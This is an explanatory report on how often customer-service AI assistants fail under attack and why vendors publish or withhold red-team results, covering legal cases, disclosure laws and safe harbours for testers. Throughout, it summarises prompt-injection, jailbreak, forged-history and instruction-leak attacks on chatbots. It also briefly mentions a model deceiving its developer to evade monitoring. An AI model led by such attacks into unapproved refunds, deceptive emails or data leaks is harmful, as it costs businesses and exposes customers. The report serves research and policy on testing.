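- Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care.
- Its statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading.
- It made the statement negligently.
- Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement.
- The reliance caused a loss.

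Rivers found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. He also found that it had not explained why customers should trust the linked page more than the chatbot, or why they should have to check one part of the site against another. He ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees.

If the retailer's assistant gives an honest customer the wrong returns date, the customer might meet the requirement of reasonable reliance. A fraudster who manipulates the assistant into promising a $240 refund probably would not. On this reasoning, a company is most likely to lose money in court over broken promises that its assistant made without being attacked. Contract terms might still protect the company. Air Canada tried to rely on such terms but never gave the tribunal a copy.

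Lawyers largely agree about the outcome but caution against reading too much into the case. Business Law Today considers it a useful reminder that companies remain liable for their AI tools, but notes that it is not a court decision. In an email to other legal academics, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) calls it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis of the problem. The Canadian law firm McCarthy Tétrault, in its analysis *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), describes it as an incremental development of the law.

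The case is also poor evidence about language models. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, and the conversation took place almost three weeks before the release of ChatGPT. Scale AI attributed the error to hallucination, but the decision does not support that explanation. The chatbot could equally have given a fixed answer that someone had written wrongly or failed to update.

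### From single cases to a failure rate

A company can confirm that its assistant failed, as Salesforce did when it acknowledged Noma's report and released a patch. But even a long list of confirmed failures cannot show how common they are, because it leaves out the assistants in which testers found no flaws.

Inti De Ceukelaire of Intigriti earned more than $50,000 in bug bounties by testing companies' customer-service chatbots over a few weekends, according to *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?* (Heaton, 2026). In one type of attack, he got a chatbot to send a deceptive email to someone else from the company's address. His earnings show that skilled testers can find valuable flaws quickly, but estimating what share of chatbots had such flaws would require knowing how many he tried. He also had a reason to start with companies that pay well and features that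 looked weak.

Selective publication makes the problem worse. Suppose outsiders test 100 shops' AI assistants and find serious flaws in ten. If they publish five of the ten failures and only one of the 90 clean results, readers will see five failures in six tests, or 83 percent, when the true rate is 10 percent. Flaws that a company finds and quietly fixes are also missing from the published record, so nobody can correct the apparent rate without knowing how many tests and fixes went unpublished.

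One remedy is to announce a test before anyone knows the result, as Fernando Irarrázaval did with his email assistant. Another is to choose the sample first and report on all of it, as Kaya and colleagues did. Their figure of 73 percent for leaked instructions is therefore a failure rate, but only for sites using one plug-in, which its maker later fixed.

Publication also affects how responsive companies appear. Under coordinated disclosure, researchers usually wait for a fix before they publish, so most published cases end with one. According to the published accounts, Eurostar, Salesforce, Lenovo, Microsoft and Google all fixed the reported flaws. Kaya and colleagues, however, reported the outcome for all eight plug-ins, and only one maker had fully fixed the forged-history flaw. Small plug-in makers may have fewer security staff than Salesforce or Google, which could explain part of the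 difference. Researchers who never get a reply may also give up without publishing. Donald wondered how many other reports Eurostar had lost when it changed its disclosure process.

Incident databases don't solve these problems. The OECD's *Lenovo AI Chatbot Vulnerability Exposes Users to Cyberattacks* (2025) is an entry with an AI-written summary in a public incident monitor. According to the summary, the flaws "enabled theft of session cookies", the data that keeps a user logged in, although Lenovo said there was no evidence that anyone had stolen customer data. Counting such entries as thefts would mix demonstrations with real losses.

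Other entries give too little information to interpret. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-49082* (2026), in the database of Spain's cybersecurity institute, is a one-line description of a flaw in a customer-support chatbot plug-in that exposes sensitive data. It rates the flaw's severity as high (7.4 out of 10) but does not specify what data the plug-in exposed or how many businesses used it.

Many of the published cases come from companies that sell security testing or products. Pen Test Partners, Noma, Tenable and Varonis all benefit when potential customers worry about chatbots, so they have a reason to publish alarming findings and stress the worst possible outcome. More than seven weeks after Salesforce's fix, Varonis' *ForcedLeak and the Future of AI Agent Security* (2025) called the Agentforce attack "actively exploitable" in poorly protected systems. Varonis had not discovered the flaw, but it could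 still use the news to promote its expertise.

Security firms have a commercial motive for reporting flaws, but a firm that invented them would soon lose its credibility. Their technical claims deserve more trust than their warnings about possible consequences, especially when the affected company confirms the flaw. Companies, in turn, have an incentive to play flaws down. They may describe a service as "experimental", as Eurostar did, or emphasise that no attacker is known to have used the flaw. That may be true, but Kaya and colleagues found that most of the vulnerable plug-ins did not record forged messages in their own logs, so a business could be attacked this way and find no trace in those logs.

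Researchers and companies can also disagree about whether a behaviour is a flaw. Costello, a researcher at the security company AppOmni, showed the software company ServiceNow how someone could manipulate agents that communicate with one another. ServiceNow replied that the system was working "as designed", AdExchanger reports. It still updated its documentation, emailed customers about the risk and credited Costello, but it left the feature on by default. A count of patched vulnerabilities would omit this case, even though businesses that kept the default setting still had the behaviour he reported.

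## Why vendors publish or withhold results

Vendors rarely explain why they keep red-team results private. A few have cited security, and lawyers have published advice to withhold results, but most accounts of vendors' motives are inferences by outsiders who looked for results and found none. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), for example, suggests that some companies may stay silent for security reasons and others may lack the authority to disclose information they have shared with governments or other companies. Both suggestions are plausible, but neither comes from a company. Even a stated reason may not be the real one, because a vendor with poor results could cite security to avoid embarrassment.

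### Five things a vendor could release

Whether secrecy makes sense depends on what the vendor would release. If the hypothetical retailer's supplier has tested its refund assistant, it could publish any of the following.

| Release | Example | What an attacker learns |
|---|---|---|
| That a test took place | An outside firm tested the assistant in May | Almost nothing |
| Scope and method | Testers posed as customers and made 400 attempts to get an unapproved refund above $100 | Which risks the vendor checked, and perhaps which it overlooked |
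| Summary rates | 12 of the 400 attempts succeeded (3 percent) | Roughly how hard the assistant is to break |
| Fixed flaws | The refund tool used to accept a customer's claim of approval and now checks staff records | A weakness to look for in products without the fix |
| Working attacks | The full conversations that obtained the refunds | A method ready to copy |

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar range of disclosure for outside reviews of AI developers. A developer could allow no information about the review, a statement only that it happened, a summary, or a detailed report. The paper recommends detailed reports at least every quarter, in which the developer may redact only narrowly defined sensitive information.

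Vendors of business software often describe their security tests without publishing the results. Salesforce's *Vulnerability/Penetration Report Summary* (2026) for Agentforce covers the tests performed and their scope but gives no details of vulnerabilities or findings, so buyers cannot learn from it how well the product performed.

### Would publication help attackers?

The security argument for withholding working attacks is strong. Attacks that break one model often work on others, as the Arena competitions showed, so a vendor that has fixed its own product could still endanger another company's customers by publishing the attack. Open-weight models carry a further risk because their developers cannot fix copies that people have already downloaded.

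MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks, tested eight open-weight models. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) withhold the exact prompts, the reusable templates and the code. They propose asking whether a release only documents a weakness or materially reduces the effort, expertise or resources needed to exploit it. They also want to stop developers from training models on the test prompts.

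MLCommons published rates despite both concerns. On average, the models gave unsafe responses to 11.08 percent of harmful requests in plain form and 18.65 percent of the same requests rewritten as jailbreaks. MLCommons also gave each of the eight models an overall grade. These results can help a buyer compare products without giving anyone an attack that works on them.

GAO did not name the four chatbots it tested because a more detailed breakdown could direct attackers to the weakest product for a particular purpose. MLCommons does not publish each model's results for each type of harm. For weapons that kill indiscriminately, Maple and colleagues expect never to publish anything more detailed than results pooled across all models. In the other categories, they withhold model-by-model results mainly because they cannot yet give reliable margins of error. They expect to publish model-by-model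 results on child sexual exploitation eventually, because child-safety experts told them that organisations responding to such abuse would find the results valuable.

An unapproved refund does much less harm than a weapon. A published rate of 3 percent might attract a few thieves to the retailer's supplier, but they could learn as much by opening a chat and trying. Knowing that the test took place and what it covered would help them even less.

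Describing a fixed flaw is riskier than publishing attack success rates but less risky than publishing a working attack. When a vendor runs the product on its own servers, one repair can protect every customer, and publishing a general description afterwards does little harm. Software that customers install themselves remains vulnerable until they update it, so the vendor has more reason to delay publication. But a delay also means that other vendors with the same weakness learn about it later.

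At least one vendor has cited security as a reason for withholding details. Red Hat, a business software company, worked with the testing firm Chatterbox Labs on the safety of its models and wrote that it could not disclose specific attack vectors "for security reasons". Security is a good reason to withhold the attacks, but it would be a poor reason to withhold the share that succeeded.

### Lawsuits and bad press

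The legal motive is better documented, because lawyers have put the advice in writing. *Applying legal privilege protection for red teaming, assessing generative AI systems* (Eichen, Leong and Chuks-Okeke) explains that thorough red-teaming leaves a long paper trail. A plaintiff could use it to show that the company knew about a flaw, which is especially damaging if the company cannot show that it acted on the finding.

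The authors therefore advise American companies to have outside lawyers direct any tests for legal risk. Attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communications made to obtain legal advice, would then probably cover the reports. Disclosing even a summary could forfeit the privilege for the underlying findings. The authors conclude that the safest course is to disclose nothing to regulators or the public, or to keep any disclosure as minimal and general as possible.

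This shows what some lawyers recommend, but not how many vendors follow the advice or withhold results because of it. Wan and colleagues infer a similar motive from what companies publish. They argue that capability results help sell a model, while risk results could increase liability and the likelihood of lawsuits from consumers and businesses that the model harms. Charnock and colleagues expect some developers to worry that outside reviewers will find improper conduct, and note that sharing internal documents can allow a court to compel disclosure of those documents.

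Secrecy offers less legal protection than it may seem to. Eichen and colleagues point out that privilege covers the report but not the facts in it, so opposing lawyers can question employees about flaws even if the employees learned of them only from a privileged document. When they wrote, no court had ruled directly on privilege for AI red-teaming. They also recommend keeping legal tests separate from ordinary business tests, as the retail chain Target did with two investigations of a data breach. A vendor that separates them could probably publish rates from its business tests without forfeiting privilege over the legal ones, although a plaintiff could still quote those rates.

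Testing can also help a company in court. The tribunal in the Air Canada case found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and a record of tests and repairs would be one way to show such care. The record would hurt the company's defense if it had found a serious flaw and not fixed it. Vendors with known, unfixed flaws therefore have the strongest legal reason to withhold their results, even though buyers most need to see them.

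Fear of bad press is a more sympathetic reason to withhold results. A vendor that reports a 3 percent failure rate may get a hostile headline, while a competitor that never tested its product gets none. Scale AI staff say the failures they find in private are often much more extreme than the ones that reach the news, because they test so broadly and deeply. These failures stay out of the news because the tests take place before launch. Scale sells this testing, so it benefits from the claim. If the claim is true, early results could make a product look far worse than the version customers eventually receive. The vendor could avoid much of this unfairness by publishing the released version's failure rate, along with the number of attempts and what counted as a successful one.

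### Results that go out of date

A developer can change a model's behaviour within days. According to VentureBeat, tests by the security firms SPLX and NeuralTrust found that 89 percent of attacks on GPT-5 succeeded at first, and fewer than 1 percent within two weeks of patching. These figures are second-hand, and if the later tests repeated the original attacks, the drop mainly shows that OpenAI had blocked those attacks. But anyone who relied on the first figure a month later could have been badly misled.

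Capability scores go out of date in the same way as red-team results, but 12 of the 13 developers in the Foundation Model Transparency Index publish them. A vendor can put a date and version number on a red-team result just as easily, and a series of dated results would show buyers whether the product was improving. Because rapid change prevents a single review from giving lasting assurance, Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to work continuously and report often.

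It is well documented that red-team results go out of date quickly. The claim that vendors withhold results for this reason is an inference, but companies do use the argument against other people's results. Google and OpenAI, for example, replied to GAO that it had tested earlier models.

### Reports for customers only

A vendor might see no need to publish results that serious customers can already get privately. ASAPP, which sells AI agents for customer service, offers penetration-test attestations and summary reports through an online "trust centre", according to a post by its head of security, Kiani. Vendors can also safely show more detail to a customer bound by a confidentiality agreement than to the public. MLCommons restricts its full evidence to authorised auditors and researchers for much the same reason.

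Sharing test reports only under nondisclosure agreements suits large buyers best. A bank can insist on seeing a report and pay someone to interpret it, while a small shop may have neither the bargaining power nor the expertise. A buyer comparing five vendors would have to sign five agreements and could not publish the comparison for others to use. The shop's customers would not see the report, even though their addresses and orders are at risk.

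A private report may not contain useful figures, because it may be an attestation that confirms only that the test happened. Confidentiality is easiest to justify for unpatched flaws and working attacks. It makes less sense for a summary rate that the vendor is already willing to give to hundreds of customers, some of whom may also buy from its competitors.

### Several companies behind one assistant

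One company may train the model, a second build the platform, and a third write the refund policy and choose the permissions. The platform vendor could fairly object that a published failure rate would describe a combination of model, policy and permissions that no customer uses. Scale AI staff make a related argument that a developer can test a model for false statements against public facts but cannot know a business's private policies. The business therefore has to check that the assistant's answers match those policies.

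The objection is correct about what one result can show, but it doesn't justify publishing nothing. The developer can test the model, the platform vendor can test its default configuration, and the retailer can test the finished assistant. Each can state which layer it tested and with what settings. Otherwise each company can leave publication to the others, and the retailer ends up with no figures.

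In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) propose making such results more useful by testing a model both with and without its safeguards. Suppose attacks succeed 20 percent of the time against the model alone and 2 percent with the vendor's filters on. A retailer that saw only the second figure might not realise how much protection it would lose by switching the filters off. Bowen and colleagues found that leading companies rarely tested both versions.

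The study of the White House commitments suggests that contracts may limit what each company can publish about the others' products. A vendor bound by such a contract could still describe its own tests and state which results it is not permitted to release.

### When silence gives a vendor away

Economists have long argued that competition should make sellers reveal the quality of their products even when no law requires it. This argument, known as unravelling, assumes that sellers know how good their products are and can prove it at no cost, and that buyers draw sensible conclusions when a seller stays silent.

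Suppose four vendors sell similar refund assistants, and each knows how often a standard set of attacks succeeds against its product. Buyers pay more for a product with a lower attack success rate. At first, buyers know only that the four products average 6 percent, and they assume that rate for any vendor that doesn't publish its own.

| Vendor | Attack success rate | When buyers treat silence as 6% | When buyers treat silence as 9% |
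|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | Publishes | Publishes |
| B | 4% | Publishes | Publishes |
| C | 8% | Stays silent | Publishes |
| D | 10% | Stays silent | Stays silent |

Vendors A and B publish because their results are better than buyers assume, while C and D stay silent because theirs are worse. Once A and B have published, buyers can work out that the silent vendors average 9 percent. That average makes C look worse than it is, so C publishes too. Only D remains silent, and buyers can infer that it has the highest rate.

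The process can stop early if tests are expensive. Suppose each percentage point off buyers' estimate is worth $1,000 to a vendor, and a credible test costs $1,500. A and B still gain from publishing. C would gain only $1,000 by moving buyers' estimate from 9 to 8 percent, so it stays silent, and buyers cannot tell it apart from D. The risk of a lawsuit works like an additional cost. A vendor may also avoid the expense by never testing. It then stays silent because it doesn't know its own rate, but buyers cannot tell whether it is hiding a bad result.

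Unravelling also fails if buyers cannot compare the results. C could design an easier test, achieve 2 percent on it and advertise the same figure as A. Buyers who could not judge how hard each test was would have to discount both figures, and A would have less reason to pay for a hard test. The current market fits this description fairly well. Maple and colleagues consider success rates difficult to compare across benchmarks, and Bowen and colleagues found that companies' evaluation methods were not standardised and that their published results were often too vague to inform policy.

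Some buyers don't ask about results. If half the buyers kept assuming that a silent vendor's results were average, C would lose two points with them by publishing its 8 percent and gain only one point with the rest, so it would stay silent even if the test were free.

A laboratory experiment supports the assumption that many buyers are not suspicious enough of vendors that withhold results. In Jin, Luca and Martin's *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), some participants decided whether to reveal private information to others. They revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, and many recipients were not sceptical enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. A retailer gets little such feedback, because it may choose an assistant only once every few years and never discover that a competing product would have stopped a particular fraud.

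Buyers can also learn little from one vendor's decision not to publish results when most vendors don't publish them either. Staufer and colleagues found no internal safety results for 25 of 30 agents, so a retailer that refused to buy from vendors without published results would have few left to choose from.

*When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) tested how much disclosure helps people choose among AI systems. Participants completed three kinds of task over ten rounds, and in each round they could hand the decision to one of ten AI systems, some of low quality. Quality depended on the system's accuracy and its data. People who saw only the accuracy scores chose much better systems than people who saw neither, and the improvement was large enough to offset a doubling in the number of low-quality systems.

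More information did not always lead to better use of AI. In the market with the most bad systems, participants who saw both scores avoided those systems, but they delegated only about 58 percent of their decisions to systems that were right 90 percent of the time. The experiment concerned accuracy, not resistance to attack, and its scores were reliable and comparable, unlike most red-team results. It still suggests that one clear figure could help a retailer more than a long technical report.

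Erlei and colleagues also review evidence from other markets. Prominent hygiene grades led restaurants to improve their practices. Public report cards for healthcare providers changed patients' choices, but they also encouraged providers to be selective about whom they treated. A vendor judged only on its attack success rate could similarly make its assistant refuse honest customers more often.

### Pressure on the people who test

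Unlike the four vendors in the example, a real company may not know its true rates if its managers discourage testers from finding problems. In *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did red-teaming or closely related work. Two of the interviews were pilots, and the other 15 participants included six people at technology companies, five university researchers, two people from outside testing firms and two who worked on government projects.

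One outside tester recalled that on the fifth day of an exercise, his boss hinted that the "blue team", which defends the system, should win to avoid trouble later. Another tested weather-forecasting software and found that his team could reach its internal systems and pause the sensors. Managers at first thought the fake disaster reports his team produced might be useful for social media promotion. When they realized how serious the flaw was, they ordered the team to stop. The defenders had no way to fix the flaw.

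Some of this pressure comes from timing. In most of the participants' organisations, red-teaming began only after the software was built, and sometimes just before its release, when a serious finding could mean expensive changes and a missed launch date. Red teams were also often junior and outnumbered. One government project had six junior testers and 17 senior engineers.

Some companies limited what testers could find. One participant checked whether a chatbot would repeat any of four to five thousand banned terms, a test that would miss most other kinds of harm. An engineer at an e-commerce company said the company did not want to be the least compliant on AI safety but would "aim to be the second least", because regulators would then be unlikely to single it out. This is a rare first-hand statement of a commercial motive for doing little, though it concerns compliance in general rather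 than the publication of results.

Ren and colleagues cannot show how common such pressure is. They found participants through social media and personal referrals, more than half had less than a year's experience, and nobody checked their accounts against company records. Conditions may also differ in other countries. The paper says companies have strong incentives not to disclose results because doing so could harm their reputation, but this point comes from earlier research, not the interviews.

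The interviews are still a good reason to ask how a published rate was produced. A company that stopped its testers on the fifth day could report every success up to then and still understate the risk. Buyers could judge the rate better if the vendor also published who ran the test, how long it lasted and whether anyone ended it early.

Outside testers can face similar pressure. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reviewed the safety policies of 12 developers and found that none promised to let external evaluators report independently and without suppression. Anthropic has since given up any veto over METR's findings, but that promise covers only METR.

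### ASAPP's unpublished rates

On 19 May 2026 ASAPP announced "Continuous Red Teaming", an automated system that attacks its customer-service agents in more than 50 ways. The tests cover some of the risks that matter most to a retailer, such as an agent revealing data from another customer's session or committing the business to an unauthorised promise. According to ASAPP's *Beyond alignment* (2026), the company runs thousands of tests and tracks the attack success rate for every model update.

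The post gives no rates, and neither does the press release from ASAPP (2026) or Help Net Security's version of the announcement, *ASAPP expands adversarial testing for enterprise AI systems*. The company also doesn't specify how many attacks it counts in each category or how often its automatic graders make mistakes. It has disclosed that it tests and some of what it tests for, but no results.

In the press release, Kiani says that buyers "need more than a vendor's word" and that vendors have to earn trust through specific metrics. The public gets only the vendor's word from the announcement. ASAPP promises customers real-time data, so they may get more, but it does not state whether this data includes the success rates.

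ASAPP does not say why it left the rates out. Security is an unlikely reason, because the company has already listed the types of attack it uses, and a percentage would add little for an attacker. A simpler explanation is that ASAPP gets credit for testing without inviting a comparison it might lose. This is an inference, and the rates could be excellent. But a vendor with excellent rates would normally want to publish them, unless it thought buyers would not know how to compare them.

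A company that measures every update could easily publish the missing rates. It already has current figures, so neither the cost of testing nor outdated results should be much of an obstacle.

### Why some vendors publish anyway

Regulation is the best documented reason for disclosure because the duties are written into law. An Illinois act, for example, requires large developers to publish a safety framework. But regulation cannot explain everything developers release. Some rules require developers to report to a regulator rather than to the public, and many apply only to the largest developers, so they may not cover a company that sells chatbots to shops.

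Companies also commit in writing to being open about evaluation results. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored these commitments and gave Anthropic 77 percent, OpenAI 64 percent and Google DeepMind 43 percent. The lowest score was zero. The scores do not measure what the companies went on to publish, but a written commitment makes it more noticeable when a company later withholds results.

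Research norms also favor publication. Scientists expect to see methods and results, and some benchmarks require more. The public benchmark JailbreakBench requires submitters to release their attack prompts openly, according to Maple and colleagues, who include employees of Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Nvidia. This requirement's influence on any particular company is an inference. It also encourages researchers to publish working attacks, which vendors have the best reason to withhold. MLCommons tries to satisfy both researchers and vendors by publishing its methods and letting approved reviewers inspect the attacks.

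Companies likely publish some results to compete on safety, a motive they have less reason to admit. VentureBeat reported that attacks in Gray Swan's prompt-injection benchmark, which Anthropic cited in its system card for Claude Opus 4.5, succeeded 4.7 percent of the time against that model, 12.5 percent against Gemini 3 Pro and 21.9 percent against GPT-5.1. A company with the best score has a clear reason to publish it, like vendor A in the example. Seeing whether the company keeps publishing the same benchmark after a competitor overtakes it would be more informative. Advertising doesn't explain every disclosure, because Anthropic and OpenAI both published unflattering results about their own models in their 2025 exercise.

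Large buyers may have more influence over the vendors of customer-service assistants, many of which publish no research and face few disclosure laws. The evidence for this is mostly indirect. Kiani's remark about procurement teams shows that one vendor, ASAPP, believes buyers want figures or wants buyers to think so, but the company names no customer that demanded them. Before signing a contract, a large retailer could require a dated success rate, the number of attempts and the definition of success. If it also required the vendor to publish those figures, smaller shops could use them too.

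## Legal duties to report and legal protection for testers

A small shop that cannot negotiate for a vendor's test results has to rely on what the law requires companies to publish. The European Union and three American states have passed laws on testing AI models or reporting their risks, but these apply mainly to companies that train the most powerful models and concern much more serious harms than a customer-service assistant issuing an unapproved refund. Evidence about customer-service assistants still comes largely from outside testers, who may risk losing their accounts or being sued.

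### What four laws require

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning highly capable models that could harm public health, safety or society on a large scale. *Article 55*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires developers to evaluate these models, "including conducting and documenting adversarial testing". They must also report serious incidents to the AI Office, the EU's regulator for these models. A voluntary Code of Practice gives developers one way to show that they comply.

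The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that the Act's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, with special rules for models already on the market. Article 55 requires developers to document their adversarial tests but not to publish them. For general-purpose models as a whole, the Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists only a summary of the training content for publication.

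The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires developers to publish more but is less specific about testing. It applies to "frontier developers", companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those whose annual revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeds $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results, and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. The framework must describe the developer's approach to using third-party assessors, but the law sets no minimum amount of testing and its testing duties don't mention adversarial tests.

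New York and Illinois later adopted much of California's wording.

| Law | Main duties fall on | Adversarial testing | Public receives | Authorities receive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties from August 2025 | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Required | Summary of training content | Reports of serious incidents |
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Not specified | Safety framework and summaries of risk assessments | Incident reports within 15 days and summaries of risks from internal use |
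| New York RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Same as California | Not specified | Same as California | Incident reports within 72 hours and summaries of risks from internal use |
| Illinois SB 315, in force from January 2027 | Same as California | Not specified | Same as California, plus redacted audit reports; framework and audit duties start in 2028 | Incident reports within 72 hours, summaries of risks from internal use, and redacted audit reports |

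The three state laws define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, escaping control, or committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. Risk from information that a user could find elsewhere in a similar form doesn't count. The definition therefore includes the comparison with a web search that Anthropic found missing from GAO's undercover test.

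A developer can meet these publication duties without releasing any attack success rates, because the laws require only summaries. It can also redact the summaries to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns permit.

The frameworks may affect testing more than the summaries do, because large developers must comply with their own frameworks. A company that promises regular red-teaming in its framework is then legally required to do it. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, breaking such a promise carries a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Legal enforcement makes promises more credible, but it also gives a cautious company a reason to promise less.

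Developers do not normally have to report a successful red-team attack to a state. Most definitions of a reportable incident require death, injury or an actual catastrophe. One also covers a model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, but it excludes tests designed to produce that behaviour. Any incident reports that developers do file are exempt from public-records requests in all three states.

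### Audits in Illinois

Illinois is the only one of the three states to require independent audits (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the law on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. From 2028, large frontier developers must hire an auditor every year. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer cannot tie the auditor's fee to the result.

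Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor can see unredacted documents and must describe any material departures from the law's requirements. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. The Act goes further than the arrangements for embedded evaluators, which the companies could choose not to offer.

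The audit checks compliance with the developer's framework but doesn't require the auditor to attack the model, so a developer could pass even if its model were easy to manipulate. A buyer would learn more if the framework promised specific tests, because the auditor would then have to check whether the developer had carried them out.

The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary and adds no legal duty to any of this.

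### Which duties reach a retailer

Suppose the hypothetical retailer has annual sales of $600 million and runs its assistant on another company's model. Its sales exceed the $500 million threshold in the state laws, but it is not a frontier developer because it has not trained a frontier model. Fine-tuning the model on its own return policies probably wouldn't change that. California and New York define a frontier developer by the computing power the company itself uses for training, and fine-tuning takes a tiny fraction of the required 10²⁶ operations.

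The retailer could be the provider of its assistant under the AI Act. The Act's definition of a provider, which SpringLex's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* inserts into the article, includes a company that has an AI system developed and puts it into service under its own name. But Article 55 covers providers of models with systemic risk, and the retailer supplies only a system built on one. Nor does the article cover the company that sold the retailer the chatbot platform, unless that company trains such a model itself.

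The testing and reporting duties discussed here, which come from four laws, therefore don't require the retailer to test its $100 refund limit or tell anyone how often the limit fails. The model developer's duties wouldn't produce that information either. A single incident would have to involve more than four million unapproved refunds of $240 each to reach the $1 billion threshold.

Other AI laws do regulate deployment. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* contrasts SB 53 with statutes such as the Colorado AI Act, which covers the downstream use of "high-risk" systems. A refund assistant seems unlikely to qualify as high-risk. Ordinary liability still applies, as it did to Air Canada, but it arises only after a customer has suffered a loss.

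The new laws may also affect the retailer indirectly. In *New York's RAISE Act Is Now Law*, Falcon Rappaport & Berkman expects the New York act to affect most businesses, if at all, through the checks they make on vendors. A retailer could ask its platform vendor for the underlying model's transparency report and any audit. These would give some information about how the developer manages extreme risks, but the retailer would still have to test the refund tool itself or rely on an outsider to do it.

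### The legal risks of testing without permission

An outsider who tries to talk the retailer's assistant into a refund may have to consider the terms of the retailer, the platform vendor and the model's developer. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) reviewed the policies seven developers had in early 2024. They found that companies including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta prohibited much of red-teaming, such as jailbreaking a model or bypassing its guardrails. Anthropic's 2023 policy explicitly prohibited "adversarial testing".

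The most immediate penalty is losing an account, which can end a researcher's other projects. In their safe-harbour paper, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues say they know of suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers, so readers cannot judge whether each suspension was unfair. They do describe one case, in which Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist whose research had found that its image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem". The cost quickly came to hundreds of dollars, and bans on credit cards and email addresses made it hard to open new accounts. The paper's description of this case is not independent, because Reid Southen co-wrote both the paper and the plagiarism research.

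Midjourney's terms at the time said that if a user knowingly infringed someone else's intellectual property and this cost the company money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You." The clause is about infringers, but a researcher testing whether the product copies films could reasonably worry about it.

In the United States, two laws add to testers' legal risk. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows a company to sue someone who accesses a computer without authorisation or goes beyond the access allowed. Whether persuading a chatbot to break its rules counts as either is a complicated legal question. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act allows lawsuits over bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. A tester who got round a chatbot's filters might face such a claim, although a filter that blocks unapproved refunds doesn't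 obviously protect a copyrighted work.

These worries have some basis in experience. Companies have used the computer-misuse law against security researchers, and researchers found the copyright provision restrictive enough to request an exemption. When *The New York Times* sued OpenAI, the company argued that the newspaper's investigation of its model amounted to hacking.

The Department of Justice announced in 2022 that it would no longer seek criminal charges under the computer-misuse law over good-faith security research, according to CyberScoop. The policy doesn't stop companies from suing, and it may not cover someone studying a chatbot's harmful advice, since such advice may not be a security flaw in the usual sense.

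Fear of these penalties can distort the public record. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues report that researchers concentrated on Meta's Llama models, which they could download and test without an account, and on OpenAI's, partly because these were widely used. The researchers also believed that some colleagues chose milder tests to avoid trouble. This evidence comes from informal conversations among people who had decided to do such research, so it doesn't show how many others decided against it. It does suggest that a product may have few published failures because its terms discouraged people from looking.

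### The 2024 safe-harbour proposal

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed that developers make two promises. Under the first, a legal safe harbour, the developer would not sue good-faith testers and would waive the parts of its terms that forbid their research. Under the second, a technical safe harbour, the developer would make reasonable efforts not to penalise testers' accounts and would restore any it suspended by mistake.

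In return, testers would follow rules that are common in security research:

- They test only the systems that the company has put in scope.
- They avoid other people's data, and stop testing and report the problem if they come across any.
- They report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.
- They don't disrupt the service or harm its users.

The tester of the refund limit could meet these conditions by using their own order and returning any money the assistant paid out. The rules would let the tester publish after the agreed period, since a promise not to sue has little public value if the tester can never publish the result.

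The protection a safe harbour gives testers depends heavily on who decides whether they acted in good faith. In early 2024, Meta and Anthropic both reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide this under their existing safe harbours, which mainly covered traditional security flaws. A tester whose results embarrassed the company would have had to trust that company to judge them fairly. The proposal would instead let testers justify their conduct in court if necessary.

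A company can waive its own right to sue testers, but it cannot protect them from criminal prosecution. This is a serious obstacle to testing image generators for child sexual abuse material, because creating or possessing such images can be a crime even for research.

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (2024), Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, three of the same researchers, made the case to American policymakers. They noted that Congress encouraged companies to protect security researchers but had not done the same for people studying AI safety.

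### Telling a tester from an attacker

Developers have good reason to hesitate over the technical safe harbour. A researcher who asks a chatbot for help with a bomb may send the same message as someone who intends to build one. If claiming to be a researcher were enough to avoid suspension, attackers would claim it too.

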